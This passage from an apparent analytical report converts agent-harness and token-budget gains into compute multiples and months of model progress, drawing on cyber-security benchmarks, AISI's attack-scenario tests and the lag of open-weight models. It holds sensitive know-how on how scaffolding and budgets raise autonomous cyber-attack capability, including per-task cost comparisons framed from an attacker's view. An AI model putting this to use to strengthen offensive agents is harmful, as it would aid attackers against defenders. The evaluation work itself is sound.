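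Fifteen trillion tokens is well beyond the compute-optimal amount for a 70-billion-parameter model, but the bound still holds. A better-planned training run could have produced the small model's old score with less compute, so the true CEG would be higher than the measured one. The differences between the two releases are a more serious problem. Llama 3.1 had newer post-training and a context window of 128,000 tokens, 16 times as long as Llama 3's. A modern harness could easily overflow the shorter window. Using the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 would remove both differences.

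The test might also fail to give a bound. Suppose the smaller model solves 20% of the tasks in the old harness and 28% in the new one, while the larger model solves 30% in the old harness. The smaller model still trails the larger one, but the new harness has closed eight of the ten points between them. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, the CEG is 6^0.8, or about 4. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 would provide a third size for checking that assumption.

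If the new harness instead raised the smaller model to 40%, the same line would give a CEG of 6², or 36. It would be safer to report only a CEG above 6, because the data don't include a score for any model larger than 405 billion parameters. If the larger model's score in the old harness had been five points lower, at 25%, a difference of two tasks on Cybench, the estimate would rise to 6⁴, or about 1,300.

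### From compute to months

Suppose the training compute of leading models grows by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years it has grown by *g^t*, so the time it takes to grow by the CEG is:

months = 12 × ln(CEG) / ln(*g*)

The choice of *g* depends on the question. If the training compute of leading models grows fivefold a year, a CEG of 5 is worth 12 months of growth in training budgets. But developers also find ways to get the same performance from less compute. If this algorithmic progress is worth another threefold a year, the two effects together are worth 5 × 3 = 15, and the same CEG is worth about seven months. The research group Epoch AI published estimates close to both rates in 2024, but the rates may have changed since. The following conversions are arithmetic based on them, in months:

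| CEG | Compute only (*g* = 5) | Compute and algorithms (*g* = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 7.1 |
| Above 6 (the Llama test, if it succeeded) | More than 13.4 | More than 7.9 |
| Above 10 (LATS on HumanEval) | More than 17.2 | More than 10.2 |
| About 400 (LATS on HotpotQA) | 44.7 | 26.5 |

Someone deciding whether to improve a harness or wait for a better model should use the last column, since the next model will benefit from both kinds of progress. Even those figures may be too high, because *g* = 15 leaves out post-training improvements.

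Because of the logarithm, the number of months is less sensitive to errors than the CEG is. Cutting the HotpotQA estimate from 400 to 90 lowers the figure in the compute-only column from about 45 months to 34. That is still a wide range, and neither figure includes the extra compute needed to run LATS.

### Months from release dates

The XBOW results allow a harness gain to be converted to months without estimating compute. Dhakal and colleagues ran three generations of GPT in plain Codex, so the scores show how quickly the models improved in a fixed harness. GPT-5 came out in early August 2025, GPT-5.2 in mid-December and GPT-5.5 in late April 2026. The average score rose by 12.5 points in each interval, the first about 4.1 months long and the second about 4.4.

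MAPTA's advantage over plain Codex, with GPT-5 in both, was 9.6 points. That is 77% of the 12.5 points that GPT-5.2 added, and 77% of 4.1 months is about three months. The same method works with log-odds in place of percentage points:

| | Gain over plain Codex | Months, using percentage points | Months, using log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA, GPT-5 | 9.6 points | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| PentestGPT V2, GPT-5.2 | 5.2 points | 1.8 | 1.4 |

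These figures come from arithmetic on the published scores. Dhakal and colleagues don't convert their residuals into months. The choice of scale matters more for PentestGPT V2 because the scores are closer to 100%. Going from 85% to 92% multiplies the odds of success by more than going from 80% to 85%, so PentestGPT V2 covered less of the distance to GPT-5.5 when measured in odds than in percentage points.

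The decimals suggest more precision than the data support. MAPTA's residual was uncertain by about eight points either way, so its gain could be worth from half a month to six months. For PentestGPT V2, the range is from slightly below zero to more than four months. These ranges treat the 12.5-point model gains as exact, although those gains also come from only two passes per model.

Interpolation also assumes that models improve steadily between releases. In practice, someone who wanted to beat MAPTA with plain Codex and one of these three models would have had to wait four months for GPT-5.2.

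On InterCode-CTF, converting a harness gain into months of model progress gives very different results depending on which models are compared. Palisade's improved harness let GPT-4o solve 36 more tasks. In Palisade's old harness, with one attempt per task, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 40 tasks, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o solved 26, and o1-preview, from September 2024, solved 49. From GPT-4o to o1-preview, models gained 23 tasks in little more than a month, so the harness gain equals about two months of progress. From GPT-4 to o1-preview, they gained nine tasks in 15 months, so the same harness gain equals five years. A useful conversion needs several models spread over a longer period.

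*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses more models to measure the gain from elicitation in calendar time. It fits one trend to scores in simple harnesses and another to the best results with stronger elicitation, then compares when each reaches the same score. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, it predicted that agents would reach 90% around March 2026 with strong elicitation and around January 2028 with standard elicitation, nearly two years later. On Cybench, the predictions were December 2026 and June 2027, only six months apart. The paper suggests that the Cybench gap is smaller because people had put far less effort into elicitation on that benchmark. A small gap in months may therefore mean only that nobody has yet built a good harness for the task.

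Agents passed 90% on Cybench before either forecast date. In *Beyond Success Rate*, GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, averaged 94% on 39 of Cybench's 40 tasks in a very simple harness. April 2026 was eight months before the forecast date for strong elicitation and 14 months before the one for standard elicitation, though the prediction interval for strong elicitation began that month. The six-month difference between the two forecasts might still have been about right, but it depends on trends that underestimated the pace of progress.

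### Months from doubling times

Time horizons provide another route. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) in *t* months. A change that raises a model's horizon from *H* to *H′* is therefore worth:

months = *D* × log₂(*H′*/*H*)

In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget rose from two to ten million tokens. That is 1.76 doublings. The Decoder reports two doubling times from the same study, and other studies of security tasks give different ones. By arithmetic, the conversions are:

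| Doubling time | *D*, in months | Value of the gain, in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Peters, June 2025 study | 5 | 8.8 |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 5.7 | 10.0 |
| AISI, November 2025 estimate | 8 | 14.1 |
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 9.8 | 17.2 |

The 5.7-month figure is the most suitable of these because it comes from the same tasks as the two horizons and from models of roughly the same period as GPT-5.3 Codex. Using it, the gain equals about ten months. The 17-month figure averages in several years of slower progress before GPT-5.3 Codex existed.

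This is a budget gain, so an estimate of harness improvement should exclude it. It may also include the effect of a second attempt, which in the earlier example raised a 3.1-hour horizon to about 7.5 hours with no extra tokens per attempt. At *D* = 5.7, that increase would account for about seven of the ten months. The example probably overstates the effect, so the extra tokens probably account for between three and ten months.

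Pairs of time horizons that differ only in the harness are rare, but METR produced some when it moved its software tasks from Vivaria to Inspect. METR found that horizons on the original task set doubled every 165 days. At that rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5's increase from 122 to 164 minutes equals about 2.3 months of progress, and GPT-4o's fall from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes equals a loss of 3.3 months. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 difference wasn't statistically significant in METR's task-by-task comparison.

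Researchers can use a doubling time even when a study reports only success rates, if they know how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of solving it. MAPTA multiplied the odds by about 1.6, which equals 0.7 doublings of task length, or four months at *D* = 5.7. This is close to the three months estimated from release dates. However, the assumed halving may not hold for the XBOW tasks.

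### AISI's fixed-budget trend

AISI's own trend comes from its tests with a simple harness and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* focuses on the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. With any one model left out, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This checks whether the result depends on one unusual model, but not whether it depends on the tasks. AISI measured how long experts took on just over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

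Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded the trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so the tests could barely set an upper limit on either model's horizon. As of May 2026, AISI couldn't tell whether the two models were exceptions or part of a faster trend.

This trend works well for converting a harness gain into months of model progress because the harness and budget stay the same. The main difficulty is the low token limit. Newer models gain more from large budgets, so with a higher limit the horizon would probably have doubled faster, and a given harness gain would equal fewer months.

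In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps on the simulated corporate network with a budget of ten million tokens. That was 8.1 more than GPT-4o, a model about 18 months older, which gives an average gain of about 0.45 steps a month. If a budget of 100 million tokens gave Opus 4.6 the full 59% improvement, the largest that AISI found, it would complete almost six more steps, equivalent to roughly 13 months of progress at that rate. Later steps may be harder than earlier ones, so the real equivalent could be longer.

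### The open-weight lag

AISI also measures in months how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading closed ones. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches an open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar performance and counts the months between their releases. This method doesn't require a doubling time or an estimate of training compute.

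On 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 from June 2026 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got no further than Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI therefore gives a range of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025.

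Lyptus reportedly found that GLM-5, an earlier model in the same series, lagged the leading closed models by 5.7 months. This equals the study's recent doubling time, which implies that GLM-5's horizon was about half of theirs when it came out.

The matches on the short tasks didn't change when AISI allowed 50 million tokens and used all 96 tasks, so the four-month lag isn't just a result of the small token budget. But AISI didn't try to find the best harness for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The comparison also gives every model the same number of tokens, not the same amount of money. On tasks that both models solved reliably, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make more than 40 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

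AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. A better harness could shorten that time. If a specialised harness gave GLM-5.2 the equivalent of three months of progress, as MAPTA may have given GPT-5, a four-month lag would shrink to about one month. No published test has measured such a gain for GLM-5.2, and the lag would shrink that much only if attackers had the harness ready when the model came out.

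### When progress speeds up

A harness that doubles a model's horizon provides a gain equal to eight months of progress at AISI's November 2025 rate, or 4.7 months at its February 2026 rate. If horizons began to double every three months, the same gain would equal three months.

Comparing harness gains from different years in months is risky because the conversion depends on how fast models were improving at the time. Suppose a 2024 harness doubled the horizon of the models of its time, and a 2026 harness does the same for current ones. If model progress had become twice as fast, the newer harness's gain would equal half as many months, and a reader might wrongly conclude that harnesses had become less useful. The two gains would be equal if stated as the number of doublings or the change in log-odds on the same tasks.

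When companies increase training compute faster, a CEG stays the same but converts to fewer months. With compute growing fivefold a year (*g* = 5), a CEG of 5 equals 12 months. If compute began to grow tenfold a year, the same CEG would equal 8.4 months.

The smaller number is right for someone deciding whether to build a harness or wait, because the next model will arrive sooner. The rate should come from the period when that person would be waiting. In a study of an older model, that period is the months after the model's release, so measuring the rate requires results from several later models in the same harness.

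### Counting harness gains twice

Many published trends combine progress in models with progress in harnesses. Using such a trend to convert a harness gain into months of model progress understates the gain. Suppose horizons on a leaderboard double every six months, and harnesses account for a third of that growth, measured in doublings. In a fixed harness, horizons would double every nine months. A new harness that doubles the horizon is worth nine months of model progress, but the leaderboard's trend would put it at six.

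Forecasters can make the opposite mistake and count harness gains twice. If the leading agent has a one-hour horizon today, the leaderboard's trend predicts four hours in a year. A forecaster who expects better harnesses to double the horizon over that year might raise the forecast to eight hours. But the trend already includes two-thirds of a doubling from harnesses. Adding only the remaining third gives about five hours.

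AISI's trend doesn't have this problem, since its harness and budget are fixed. A forecaster who wants to know what agents could do with better harnesses and larger budgets can add the estimated gains from both to the trend, after checking how much they overlap. For example, part of the gain from compaction depends on a large budget, so adding separate estimates could count that part twice.
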